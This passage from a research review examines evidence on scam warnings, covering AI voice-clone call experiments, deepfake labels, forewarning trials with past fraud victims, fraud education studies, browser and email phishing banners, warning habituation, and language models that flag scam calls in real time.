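The same five AI voices made three of the scam calls, one about a MasterCard account, one about a Gmail account and one asking for a donation. The odds that people would or might comply were about three times higher for the donation call than for the MasterCard call, and more than five times higher for the call that cloned a sister's voice. This implies that only about one person in ten was open to the MasterCard call. Human actors had about the same success with the emotional stories. When an actor read the donation script,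 33% of people would or might comply.

Participants' ratings of how persuasive the caller was also predicted compliance better than their ratings of how human the voice seemed, whether they thought they were listening to an AI or a person. By itself this is weak evidence, because "I found the caller persuasive" and "I would do what the caller asked" are nearly the same answer. The difference between the donation and MasterCard calls is better evidence that the story matters, because Heiding and colleagues assigned the stories at random and used the same voices for both.

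Heiding's participants were poor at telling AI voices from human ones. They correctly identified about 70% of the AI callers, but only 24% to 46% of participants, depending on the recording, recognised a human caller as human. Their d′ was between about −0.2 and 0.4, with a strong bias towards answering "AI" (c between −0.6 and −0.3). Kirk's listeners were biased towards answering "human". The most likely reason for the difference is that Heiding's participants were hearing scams. The same voices seemed less human and less trustworthy reading a scam script than reading a neutral one, so people were partly judging the voice by the script. Regular users of AI were no better at telling the voices apart than people who never used it.

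If the story matters more than whether the voice seems artificial, campaigns that teach people to recognize AI voices are addressing the wrong problem. Someone could correctly judge whether a caller is an AI or a person and still send money. Heiding and colleagues also argue that AI calls are dangerous mainly because they are cheap, and less because they are more persuasive. They estimate that human callers would lose money at US wages, while some AI systems could already make a small profit. If so, the public can expect more calls with familiar stories, and a warning about those stories would apply whether the caller is an AI or a person.

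The cloned sister was not the listener's own sister, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of a loved one's voice. Barrington's results suggest that listeners would usually mistake a clone of such a voice for the real one. Voices also persuade in ways people don't notice. Kimberly Hyun, a persuasion researcher at the University of Cincinnati, found that investors on the television show *Shark Tank* more often backed entrepreneurs whose voices resembled a judge's, according to the news site InternetUA (2026), which relays the finding from The Wall Street Journal. A researcher interviewed in Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* says AI voices are more persuasive when they somewhat resemble the listener's own.

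### What happens when people know it is fake

A warning could tell listeners that a recording is artificial when they can't tell for themselves. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain, that tested such warnings on video. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness accused a local politician of being the driver. Some of them first saw a label saying the video had been flagged as a deepfake and was likely to be false. Everyone then rated whether the politician was guilty.

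People who saw the label thought the politician less guilty than people who watched the video without it, but more guilty than people who had seen no video. In the first experiment, the label accounted for about 27% of the variation in whether people thought the video was fake, but only 13% of the variation in how guilty they thought the politician was. In the second, the figures were 18% and 6%. People accepted that the video was fake more readily than they gave up what they had learned from it. When a voiceover also said the witness had fraud convictions, the label and the voiceover together removed only about half of the video's effect.

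Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, two of Spearing's co-authors, had already found the same thing with a fake confession. Viewers warned that the confession was a deepfake thought the accused less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but the confession still influenced them.

Some of this influence is reasonable. The label called the video "likely" to be false, so it might have been true, and people who saw no video had no particular reason to suspect the politician. Spearing and colleagues also offer a psychological explanation. A correction can remove a piece of the story without replacing it, and people go on using the discredited piece because the account makes no sense without it. Judging a politician's guilt is very different from deciding whether to send bail money, but the explanation fits a phone scam rather well. A mother who learns that the sobbing voice may be artificial still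 doesn't know whether her daughter is safe until she hears from her.

Spearing and colleagues gave the fake witness a British accent in one version and an Indian accent in another, expecting British viewers to trust her less with the Indian accent. Viewers instead thought the Indian-accented version was more reliable and less likely to be a deepfake. Spearing and colleagues suggest that flaws are easier to hear in a familiar accent. Kirk's idea that people expect AI to speak only in a standard accent would predict the same result.

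### Should a warning mention AI?

The argument for mentioning AI in warnings is that some people still treat a familiar voice as proof of identity. Someone who has never heard of voice cloning has no reason to check that a caller who sounds like their daughter really is her, and a rule about checking will seem absurd just when they need it. In a Starling Bank survey cited by Abertay University, nearly 46% of UK adults did not know that voice-cloning scams exist. Kirk's experiments suggest that a specific fact about what AI can do changes how people hear a voice, while a general call for caution may not.

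The case against warning people about AI is that it prompts them to judge whether the caller is an AI, which they do badly. Suppose a woman refuses money only to callers who sound artificial, and judges voices as well as Barrington's listeners did. She would turn away 61% of clones, 33% of human fraudsters and 33% of her real relatives, since her test can't tell one human caller from another. She would be less protected against human fraudsters, who would benefit from sounding real, than against clones. This is a serious gap because, as far as anyone knows, most reported fraud doesn't involve AI.

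General warnings may also do wider damage. Spearing and colleagues cite research in which telling people that synthetic content exists did little or nothing to help them detect it, and often made them trust everything less, including what was true. In their own second experiment, people who had seen the deepfake label also trusted the accompanying voiceover less. In fraud, such distrust does little harm if people respond by calling back.

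A warning that names the request avoids most of these problems, because people can notice the request even while they believe the caller. There is some evidence that clear instructions about requests help. In Figueiredo and colleagues' *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), an AI system phoned participants and tried to extract sensitive information. The system succeeded less often as the researchers gave successive groups more explicit instructions about protecting that information, but 20 of the 60 people in the last group still disclosed it. These were test calls with no savings at stake, and the researchers did not compare their instructions with a warning about AI.

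A warning about voice scams can combine the two approaches in one sentence if it gives AI as the reason to check and the request as the signal to do so. "Anyone's voice can be copied, so if a caller asks for money, check before you pay" tells people that a familiar voice isn't proof of identity, without asking them to judge a recording. The request, rather than a suspicion of AI, should prompt the check, because people who think a caller sounds human should still check. The warning should also mention local accents where people assume that machines can't imitate them, as Kirk's Scottish listeners did.

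There is less reason to mention AI in warnings about written messages than in those about cloned voices. Few people treat good prose as proof of who sent an email, so telling them that AI can write well doesn't correct a mistake like trusting a familiar voice. Campaigns do need to withdraw the old advice to look for spelling mistakes.

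## Which warnings given in advance have changed what people do?

Few researchers have managed to warn some people and not others, and later compare how the two groups respond when a scammer contacts them. The best evidence comes from a trial that counted payments to real criminals.

### Letters to people who had already paid

The US Postal Inspection Service, which investigates mail crime, looks for addresses where people are sending money for fake lotteries, prizes or psychic readings. When it finds one, it holds the envelopes for three months, then mails them back with a yellow "Return to Sender" sticker and no explanation. In *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023) used the return addresses to identify people who had recently fallen for a scam.

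The inspectors supplied 26,230 addresses. The researchers removed incomplete and duplicate addresses, which left 2,857 households. Many of these households had been paying scammers for years. About 70% also appeared in customer databases that the service had seized from four mail-fraud businesses, which operated between 1999 and 2018.

The researchers randomly divided the households into three groups. One got only its returned envelope. The second also got a letter from the Postal Inspection Service telling people that they had paid a scammer and might be targeted again, and explaining how to spot mail scams. The third got the letter with a brochure calling on them to become "Fraud Fighters", then four more mailings two weeks apart, including a tabloid newspaper, a brochure about the scammers and a thank-you card. An early mailing contained a magnet to encourage people to open the later ones.

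For four months from late March 2023, the inspectors went on intercepting payments, and the researchers checked the return addresses against their list.

| Group | Households | Paid a scammer again | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mailing | 766 | 219 | 28.6% |
| One letter | 763 | 200 | 26.2% |
| Letter and repeated mailings | 724 | 170 | 23.5% |

*Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated mailings reduced the share who paid again by five percentage points (p = 0.029). The counts imply a 95% interval from about 1 to 10 points. The single letter's reduction of 2.4 points could easily be due to chance. So could the difference between the single letter and the repeated mailings, so the trial doesn't prove that repeated mailings work better than one letter.

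*A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) reports a reduction of 22.4%, which matches the fall in the number of households that paid, from 219 to 170. Part of that fall occurred because the third group was smaller. The share of households that paid fell by less, 18% in relative terms.

The group was smaller because the researchers dropped any address from which mail bounced back. This removed 229 households due to get repeated mailings and 186 from the group that got nothing. Dropping people after random assignment can bias a result, but it probably did little harm here, because the gap between the two groups would still be about five points if none of the dropped households had paid again.

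A bigger limitation is that the trial can't show whether the benefit lasted. The last mailing went out in early May, so the group was still receiving material for part of the monitoring period, and the inspectors watched for only about two and a half months after the mailings ended. Langton and colleagues had planned to follow people for six months to a year, but had to stop when the contractor who monitored outgoing mail at New York's JFK Airport left and the service could not fill the post. The inspectors' list also didn't record postmarks, so some payments may have been mailed before the first letter arrived, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was.

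Most of the improvement came from the households that had been paying scammers the longest. Of these, 31.6% paid again without any mailing, compared with 25.6% after repeated mailings. Long-term victims like these account for much of the money lost. In the seized databases, the 9% of victims who had paid more than 20 times supplied 62% of the scammers' $347 million. However, the trial measured how many households paid again, not how much they paid, so it doesn't show how much money the mailings saved.

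The choice of recipients also made the trial possible. More than a quarter of the unwarned households paid again within four months, so about 750 households per group were enough to detect an 18% reduction. Among people with a 1% risk over the same period, reliably detecting the same reduction would take about 44,000 households per group. This is one reason Spar Nord's message to ordinary bank clients could have helped some of them without the researchers detecting it.

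*Scam warning letters and risky financial transfers*, a short summary by the consultancy The Decision Lab, reports that letters from the Australian consumer regulator reduced risky transfers by 75%. According to the summary, the letters went to potential victims and described the risks in terms of either gains or losses. The summary doesn't give the number of recipients, the period or any comparison group, and it doesn't name an official evaluation. The design is therefore unclear, and the 75% figure is not usable evidence that the letters worked.

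The American trial shows how misleading such a figure can be. Every household in it had paid a scammer at least once, and 71% of those that got no mailing did not pay again during the four months of monitoring. If the inspectors had written to all the households and compared behaviour before and after, they could have credited the letter with a fall of around 71% even if nobody had read it.

### Phone calls followed by a staged scam

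Researchers who can't observe payments to criminals can simulate the fraud instead. In a 2003 AARP study called *Off the Hook*, trained volunteers phoned people whose names the FBI had found on fraudsters' call sheets. Jensen and colleagues report that the volunteers reached 119 people and, at random, either warned them about telemarketing fraud or asked them about television shows. Within five days, each person got another call with a mock fraudulent sales pitch. Those who had heard the warning were significantly less likely to fall for it.

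Anthony Pratkanis, a psychologist on the team, described a series of such experiments in his *Testimony to United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (2005). He said that the volunteers' calls had cut the number of victims by half, even though professional telemarketers made the fake pitches. This is evidence about compliance, because the people called didn't know that the pitch was a test. But the samples were small. If the 119 people were split evenly and the warning cut compliance from 50% to 25%, the 95% interval for that 25-point reduction would run from about 8 to 42 points. The follow-up was also very short, so someone warned on Monday would probably still have the warning in mind when the fake pitch came on Friday.

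Pratkanis thought the most important part of the message was a plan for ending the call, which makes people feel they can take charge and hang up. In undercover recordings he played for the senators, one scammer claimed, "Ma'am, it's illegal to hang up on a verification," and another called the target stupid and threatened to slap her. Someone with a plan doesn't have to win an argument with such a caller. Pratkanis also reported that messages that make people frightened or defensive don't work and may even increase the number of victims, which gives some support to Bada and colleagues' doubts about using fear.

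The calls failed to help about half of the potential victims. Pratkanis suggested that repeat victims find it hard to see themselves as capable people while accepting that they have just sent money to a scammer, so they avoid acknowledging the scam. The postal campaign gave its recipients a more flattering role, as people who fight fraud and help others avoid it. That might explain why it seemed to work on long-standing victims, but the trial didn't compare this message with a plainer one sent equally often.

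A larger experiment by Scheibe and colleagues (2014) tested how long the effect of a phone warning lasts. The Postal Inspection Service helped identify 895 past victims, and the researchers included them without asking for consent, as Daiku and colleagues note. Asking would have alerted them to the test. AARP volunteers then phoned them and either warned them about the type of scam the researchers would later imitate, warned them about a different scam, or asked them questions about television.

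In the test described in Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, a research assistant called each person two or four weeks after the first call. The assistant said that the person qualified for a federal stimulus grant and that a company would help with the application for a $279 fee. Unlike a real fraudster, the assistant didn't ask for a bank account number, only for agreement to receive a package containing information and an invoice. The researchers sorted the answers into four groups: unequivocal acceptance, sceptical acceptance, ambivalent refusal and unequivocal refusal.

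Both warnings made people less likely to accept without hesitation. People warned about the same scam more often refused outright, while those warned about a different scam more often accepted sceptically, which still meant agreeing to take the package. The warning about the same scam worked only at two weeks, but the warning about the different scam still had an effect at four weeks.

This pattern is a problem for campaigns about AI. Warning people about a call from jail in a grandson's cloned voice might lead them to refuse exactly that call for a short time, while broader advice would make them warier of many calls but less firm in refusing them. However, it would be odd for the less relevant warning to last longer, and the result may be partly chance. If Scheibe and colleagues divided the 895 people evenly among three messages and two delays, each group had about 150 people. With groups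 that size, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 16 percentage points or more, so the specific warning could still have had a worthwhile effect at four weeks.

Phone calls are more expensive than leaflets, but a programme can still make them in large numbers. AARP reports that volunteers at its call centres in Denver and Seattle completed 131,733 calls to potential victims in 2015. A foundation supported the programme with $200,000 a year, or about $1.50 a call, though there may have been other costs. AARP also says that people who hear anti-fraud messages are a third less likely to respond to a dishonest pitch, which is lower than Pratkanis's 50%.

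### What a reminder adds

Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, tested whether a few minutes of online teaching could do something similar for the general public. The study ran in May 2019 with 1,976 members of a nationally representative US panel. A third watched a three-minute video about investment fraud, a third read the same information and a third got no lesson. The lesson described five tactics: promising huge returns, posing as an expert, claiming that many similar people have already invested, creating urgency, and offering a small gift so that the target feels obliged.

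Everyone then read three investment offers, two based on real frauds and one copied from a large brokerage firm. They rated how likely they would be to invest if they had the money, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (extremely). Three months later, half of those given a lesson got it again as a reminder, in the format they hadn't yet seen. After six months, 1,780 people rated the same offers and three new ones.

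| Average willingness to invest (1 to 10) | No lesson | Text only | Video only | Lesson and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent offers, straight after the lesson | 5.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | – |
| Genuine offer, straight after the lesson | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.8 | – |
| Fraudulent offers, after six months | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Genuine offers, after six months | 4.8 | 4.5 to 4.8 | 4.5 to 4.8 | 4.6 |

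At first, the lessons cut interest in the frauds by about 40% and interest in the genuine offer by much less, so people had learned to tell the offers apart and had not just become wary of investing. Six months later, a single lesson had no detectable effect. People who had also received the reminder were still about 10% less interested in the frauds than people who had received no lesson, and their interest in genuine offers was not significantly lower.

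Descriptions of this result seem to conflict. *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) cites the experiment as evidence that effects can last for six months, but that is true only of people who got a reminder. The journal version of the study, *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2022), states more exactly that the effects last for at least three months "if, and only if" people get a reminder.

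Even this may overstate the reminder's effect. At the six-month test, people in the reminder group had last seen a lesson three months earlier, while those in the other groups had last seen one six months earlier. Nobody tested people three months after a single lesson, and they might have done just as well. Either explanation would support repeating the lesson at least every few months, but it remains unknown whether people remember more after each repetition or forget at the same rate every time.

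The study measured what people said they would do with imaginary money, which is weaker evidence than the actual payments that the postal inspectors counted. The reminder also had almost no effect on the third of participants who scored lowest on cognitive tests, or on the third who knew least about finance. The written lesson alone may even have backfired among the low scorers. Six months later, they rated their own risk of losing money on the frauds lower than similar people who had had no lesson rated theirs. Burke and colleagues argue that more sophisticated people need the lesson more because they are more likely to invest. That argument is reasonable for investment fraud, but it doesn't apply to phone calls about a relative in trouble, which anyone can get.

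At six months, people in every group, including those who had received the reminder, were more willing to invest in the frauds than in the genuine offers, though the lessons narrowed the gap.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

Burke and colleagues could distinguish learning to spot scams from general suspicion because they included genuine offers. Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025), in *ShieldUp!*, did the same in a larger test of a mobile game. The game draws on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire introduced in 1961. The theory holds that people who meet a weakened form of a persuasive argument, along with a rebuttal, can better resist the full version later. Players make choices in simulated scams, and after each one the game explains the tactic, such as a false claim of authority, time pressure, or a small request that leads to larger ones. The game ends with a quiz.

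Roy and colleagues randomly assigned 3,000 people in India to three groups. One played ShieldUp! for about 15 minutes, another spent about 10 minutes on existing awareness videos and safety tips, and the third played a simple game about a running dinosaur, as a control for the effect of spending time on a phone. Before and after, everyone judged five scams and five genuine situations, shown as interactive mock-ups of apps and messages.

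People who played ShieldUp! became better at identifying scams than both other groups. Roy and colleagues call its effect moderate compared with the dinosaur game, and the effect of the videos and tips smaller. Both ShieldUp! and the videos also made people more suspicious of some genuine offers, such as cashback rewards and shopping discounts. When Roy and colleagues tested people again 21 days later, this suspicion had faded, but ShieldUp! players were still better at identifying scams.

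If this is right, players kept the skill and lost the unwanted suspicion, which is what a campaign should aim for. But according to the researchers' diagram of the experiment, they contacted only the ShieldUp! and awareness groups after 21 days, so they had no untaught group to show how much people improve just by taking the test again. They had also based both the game and the test on the same 31 stories from victims, which may have favoured people who had played the game. The test also measured only whether people could tell real from fake, not whether they would comply.

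Other training has made people more suspicious without making them better at telling fraudulent messages from genuine ones. Byrne and colleagues worked with Amana Market, a digital platform for agricultural trade in Nigeria, and brought 780 people, most of them small business owners, into a laboratory. The researchers randomly divided participants into four equal groups. One got no training, one read a general warning, one learned seven signs of fraud, and one learned the same signs with examples in a session of up to 25 minutes. Both groups that learned the signs also wrote them down from memory. All 780 people then judged 20 messages and other communications, half of them fraudulent.

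None of the training improved overall accuracy. People who had the longest training were about three percentage points better at recognising fraud, which could easily be chance, and about five points worse at recognising genuine messages. The second result is only weakly significant, and the trial was too small to measure an effect of that size reliably. In Byrne and colleagues' main analysis, the baseline rates of correct answers were 71.8% for fraudulent messages and 59.1% for genuine ones. Starting from those rates, the two changes leave discrimination (d′) at about 0.8 and move response bias (c) from −0.17 to −0.28, which looks like a rise in suspicion. The training probably made people distrust genuine messages more, though the evidence isn't strong.

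The training also made the two groups that learned the signs of fraud 3% to 5% more confident in their answers, but no more accurate. Four weeks later, the trained groups did a little better on a quiz about those signs, so they had learned something, but it hadn't helped them judge the messages. Evaluating the training by quiz scores and confidence, as many campaigns do, would have made it look successful.

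Two other experiments had similar results. According to Byrne and colleagues, Kubilay and colleagues (2023) found that teaching people in Kenya about fraud made them more sceptical of both fraudulent and legitimate messages, but no more accurate overall. Klement, in *From scam to spam*, explains that genuine messages from the banks contained some of the warning signs people had learned to look for. *Spot the Scam* (2026) tested younger and older adults on legitimate and scam emails before and after a lesson, which they either read or did interactively. Neither age group became better at telling the emails apart with either version, and both leaned towards calling emails scams.

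### How much suspicion costs

*Spot the Scam* treats the extra caution as a benefit because it may make people less vulnerable to fraud. Whether it is a benefit depends on how common scams are. Suppose that one in every 100 urgent requests for money or information is a scam and that, as in the earlier example of cloned voices, a campaign raises the share people doubt from 30% to 60% for both scams and genuine requests.

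| Out of 100 urgent requests | Before the campaign | After the campaign | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams that people doubt (of 1) | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Genuine requests that people doubt (of 99) | 29.7 | 59.4 | +29.7 |

With the campaign, people catch 0.3 more scams and doubt 29.7 more genuine requests, or 99 more false alarms for every extra scam caught. As before the campaign, 99% of the requests people doubt are genuine, so their doubt is no better a sign of a scam.

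Experiments tend to hide this problem because about half of their test items are fraudulent. If 50 of the 100 requests were scams, the same rise in suspicion would catch 15 more scams and cast doubt on 15 more genuine requests, which looks like a fair exchange. The Nigerian results, a gain of three percentage points in success with scams and a loss of five with genuine messages, look much worse at a realistic rate of fraud. If one message in 100 were a scam, people would catch one extra scam in about 3,000 messages and wrongly reject nearly 150 more genuine ones.

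If people respond to the campaign in the table by calling back to check, again at $5 a check, every 100 requests lead to 30 more checks, which cost $150. If the checks always work, they prevent 0.3 frauds, so the campaign pays for itself if the average fraud would have taken more than $500. If people refuse the requests instead, and each wrong refusal does $100 worth of harm, the average fraud would have to take more than $9,900. A campaign that tells people only to be suspicious leaves them to choose between checking and refusing, and refusing is easier when the request comes by text or email.

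A rule that applies only to requests to move money or read out a code would also cause far fewer false alarms, because most messages from a bank ask for neither.

### What the successful trials have in common

Some features recur across the trials with positive results, but none appears in all of them.

| Trial | Recipients at known risk | Live contact | Practice | Reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
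| AARP's 2003 calls | Yes | Yes | Discussed what to do | No |
| Scheibe and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not reported | No |
| Burke and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |
| Langton and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Roy and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |

The three trials that measured responses to a real or staged scam all studied people who had paid scammers before or whose names were on scammers' lists. One reason is that these people fall for scams often enough for researchers to see a difference. Another may be that they benefit most from a warning. The other two trials studied members of the general public and measured intentions or judgements.

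The trials provide little evidence about which features made the difference. Burke and colleagues ran the clearest test because they randomly assigned reminders, but people who got a reminder had also been taught more recently. Roy and colleagues compared a game with videos, but the game took longer. None of these trials compared a phone call with a letter saying the same thing. The failure in Nigeria is another reason not to assume that a warning with the listed features will work. Participants there worked through the material, wrote down what they had learned and took the test almost at once, yet they did no better on it.

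The trials with the most realistic outcomes included no genuine requests, so nobody knows whether the postal campaign led people to throw away letters from real charities, or whether AARP's calls made them hang up on their own bank. That risk is probably worth taking for people who regularly send money to fake lotteries, but it is less clear whether it is worth taking for everybody else.

Langton and DeLiema (2025), in *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign*, note that the postal trial didn't test scams by phone, text message, website or social media, and didn't include younger people or people who had never responded to a scam. They suggest that a warning may work best when it arrives through the same channel as the scam. If so, warnings about voice phishing would work best by phone, and there would be limits to what we can infer from letters about lotteries.

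None of the successful trials tested a warning about AI-enabled fraud. The staged scams offered grants, prizes or investments, and the callers were strangers. Someone who has learned to turn down a stranger's offer may react differently to what sounds like their daughter crying on the phone. The trials also didn't measure whether people rang back on a known number, since hanging up or declining counted as success.

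A realistic trial of a voice-clone warning would be difficult to justify. Scheibe and colleagues could offer people a fake grant without their consent because the worst result was an unwanted package, but a fake call from a child in jail could be terrifying. Families could instead agree to receive one staged call at an unknown time in the following months, with a less frightening story and a voice cloned with the relative's consent. Knowing a call might come would make people more cautious, so the trial would overstate how many people resist the scam. It would still show whether people who had heard the warning were more likely to ring back than people who hadn't.

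## Do warnings shown during a message or a call work?

A warning that appears while the email is open or the caller is still talking avoids the forgetting seen in those trials. It can also reach people who suspect nothing.

A warning shown during a message or a call needs a reliable detector, few false alarms and an interruption that busy people notice. Web browsers had phishing warnings by 2007, and experience with them shows how much each condition matters.

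### What browser warnings taught

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, tested browser warnings on 60 people who thought they were in a study of online shopping. Participants used their own credit cards to buy paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from an eBay shop. After each purchase, the researchers sent a phishing email that imitated the shop and said the order would be cancelled unless the buyer clicked a link. The link led to a fake login page.

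Some participants then saw a passive warning, a small box that they could only dismiss. Others saw a blocking warning, which covered or dimmed the page until they chose to leave or continue.

| Warning | People | Entered details on a fake page |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking (Firefox) | 20 | 0 |
| Blocking (Internet Explorer) | 20 | 9 |
| Passive (Internet Explorer) | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

The passive warning worked no better than no warning. It took up to five seconds to appear, and people who had already begun typing dismissed it without noticing. Six of the ten people missed it at least once for this reason.

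Both blocking warnings required users to make a choice, but Internet Explorer's failed to protect nearly half of its users. The browser showed a similar page for less serious problems, such as an expired security certificate, and half of these users thought they had seen the phishing warning before. "Oh, I always ignore those," one person said. The researchers assigned people to groups by the browser they already used, so the two sets of users may have differed in other ways.

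The warnings protected some people without changing their minds. About a third of those who obeyed the warning and left the fake page expected to lose their orders because they still thought the email was genuine. Two others closed the warning four or five times without reading it, decided the website was broken and gave up.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) counted what people did after more than 25 million browser warnings in Firefox and Chrome in May and June 2013. Both browsers by then used full-page blocking warnings. People continued past 9.1% of phishing warnings in Firefox and 18.0% in Chrome. The study had no unwarned group and included only people who shared usage statistics, but it recorded real behaviour outside the laboratory.

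People ignored certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm that it has reached the real website, much more often than phishing warnings. They continued past 33.0% of certificate warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. This is probably in part because phishing warnings were almost always right, while badly configured servers often set off certificate warnings. The gap between the browsers may be partly because Chrome repeated the warning at every visit, while Firefox remembered sites the user had accepted. Chrome also didn't let users bypass a fifth of its certificate warnings, many of them on important sites such as PayPal, so the warnings they could ignore were probably for less important sites.

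### Banners on suspicious emails

Email filters often can't identify phishing reliably enough to block a message, so many email programs put a warning banner above it instead. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2022) tested such banners over 15 months at a large company in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Ho and colleagues cited this Swiss study for its discouraging results on training.

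Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. It randomly assigned a third of the employees to see a short banner saying that the email looked suspicious. Another third saw a banner that also listed reasons, such as a mismatch between the sender's name and address, and the rest saw no banner. The researchers counted clicks and "dangerous actions", such as entering a password or letting an attached document run hidden commands.

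| Banner | Clicks | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,964 | 2,994 |
| Short | 1,427 | 998 |
| Detailed | 1,289 | 893 |

Each group received about 39,000 emails. People clicked on roughly 10% of emails without a banner, 3.6% with a short one and 3.3% with a detailed one. The short banner cut dangerous actions by two-thirds and clicks by 64%, about five times the relative reduction from training in San Diego. The extra reasons in the detailed banner made no significant difference.

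These results are for a detector that never makes a mistake, because the company put banners only on its own fake emails and not on the real messages that its filter flagged as suspicious. Employees never saw a banner on a genuine invoice, and some may have learned that a banner meant a test. A filter in everyday use would flag some legitimate emails, and the banners would probably help less as people noticed these mistakes.

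### Training that made people less careful

The company also chose half of the employees at random to see a training page whenever they fell for a fake email. They didn't have to read it. Over the 15 months, this half clicked on 3,593 emails, compared with 3,087 for the other half, and took 27% more dangerous actions. Because the assignment was random, the selection problem in Hydari and colleagues' data can't explain the gap.

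Lain and colleagues suspect that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page chose the answer that it made them feel safe, and 40% chose the answer that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 employees approached completed the questionnaire, so the explanation is tentative. Training slightly reduced clicks in San Diego, so the harm may be specific to this company or this page. But a similar effect could weaken scam alerts if people come to trust any call that doesn't set one off.

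### Employees as a detector

Someone has to spot a new phishing campaign before software can warn others about it, and the company's employees were good at this. The company had added a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports of a simulated email arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if criminals emailed 100 people in a company of 1,000, between eight and 25 would report the email, very probably including one in the first five minutes. Reporting did not decline over the 15 months.

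In the last five months, employees reported real phishing 918 times. The researchers searched for similar messages and traced 252 large campaigns totaling 28,830 emails.

The 68% accuracy of the employees' reports is inflated because it counts the simulated emails as correct reports. Of the 7,191 real emails they reported, about half were harmless, a third were spam and only 18% were malicious. The system still worked because a second, stricter filter checked every report, leaving the IT department about 1.5 decisions a day. A public service that collected reports of scam calls would need a similar way to sort them.

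It would also have less information to work with. An email campaign leaves thousands of similar messages to search for, whereas a phone company mostly has the caller's number. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* that scammers evade blacklists and call-blocking apps by faking their phone numbers or changing them often.

### Why people stop noticing

Even an accurate warning becomes less effective as people see it repeatedly and pay less attention to it, which is called habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans and found that activity in the visual areas fell sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that.

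Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), followed this decline in attention for longer, scanning people's brains and tracking their eye movements over a working week. Attention to the warnings partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week. They then ran a three-week field experiment with the messages that appear when a phone app asks for access to private data. People heeded these less as the weeks passed.

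In both experiments, some people saw polymorphic warnings, which look different each time they appear. A warning might gain a symbol or a red background, jiggle, or zoom. Attention to these fell more slowly, and people still heeded them at a high rate after three weeks. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), from the BYU Marriott School of Business at the researchers' own university, puts the improvement at "20 percent more of the time". The messages had nothing to do with fraud, so the size of the benefit may not carry over.

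Scam calls are rare for most people, but habituation to other notifications can still make them less attentive to a scam alert. In an online experiment, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) found that people who had got used to a frequent, unimportant notification paid less attention to a one-time security warning and were less likely to obey it. The effect was stronger when the two looked alike, and fatigue did not explain it. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, reports two field experiments and a brain-scanning study. It argues that the effect can occur even in people who consciously know the difference between the two kinds of message, and that giving security warnings a distinct look or a different way of responding reduces it. A scam alert that resembles a software update notice would therefore be easier to ignore.

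The timing of a warning also matters. In an experiment by Jenkins, Vance and colleagues, 79% of people ignored a security message that appeared while they were watching a video, and 87% ignored one that appeared while they were transferring a confirmation code, according to a summary on the technology news site Slashdot. People noticed messages more when they weren't busy, such as after the video had finished. Phone scammers rarely give their victims such a pause, and they often want the victim to copy out a code.

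### Recognising a scam while the caller is talking

Fraudulent websites stay online long enough for Google to list them, but software that warns people during a call must judge the conversation before it ends. Shen and colleagues tested whether five general-purpose language models could do this. After each speaker's turn, the model read the transcript so far and classed the call as fraud or safe. The transcripts were of Chinese-language calls, and the researchers did not test the system on users.

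On transcripts of real calls, taken from video sites such as YouTube, the models caught nearly every scam, and at least 94% of their alerts were correct. They did worse on invented conversations in which the innocent calls also contained suspicious words. There, only 70% to 77% of most models' alerts were correct, which implies that those models flagged roughly 30% to 40% of the innocent calls. In one example, the model flagged a call as fraud when an airline agent helping a customer rebook a flight mentioned payment.

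Letting the models answer "uncertain" raised the share of correct alerts on the invented calls from 70% to 83% and 85% for two of them. But the models also missed more scams and raised the alarm later. When a caller posed as a police officer, the original version flagged the call at the sixth utterance. The version that could answer "uncertain" flagged it at the tenth, when the caller asked for identity card details. An alert at that point is still in time if it appears immediately, before the victim answers.

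As with people's own suspicion, the rarity of scams makes most alerts wrong unless false alarms are very few. If p is the share of calls that are scams, and H and F are the shares of scams and genuine calls that set off the alert, then

share of alerts that are correct = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

Suppose one call in 1,000 is a scam and the detector catches every scam. One of the models flagged about 4% of the real innocent calls. At that rate, people would get about 40 false alarms for every scam, and about 2% of alerts would be correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.1% for half of the alerts to be correct. To be confident of a rate that low, researchers would need to test the detector on about 3,000 innocent calls without a false alarm.

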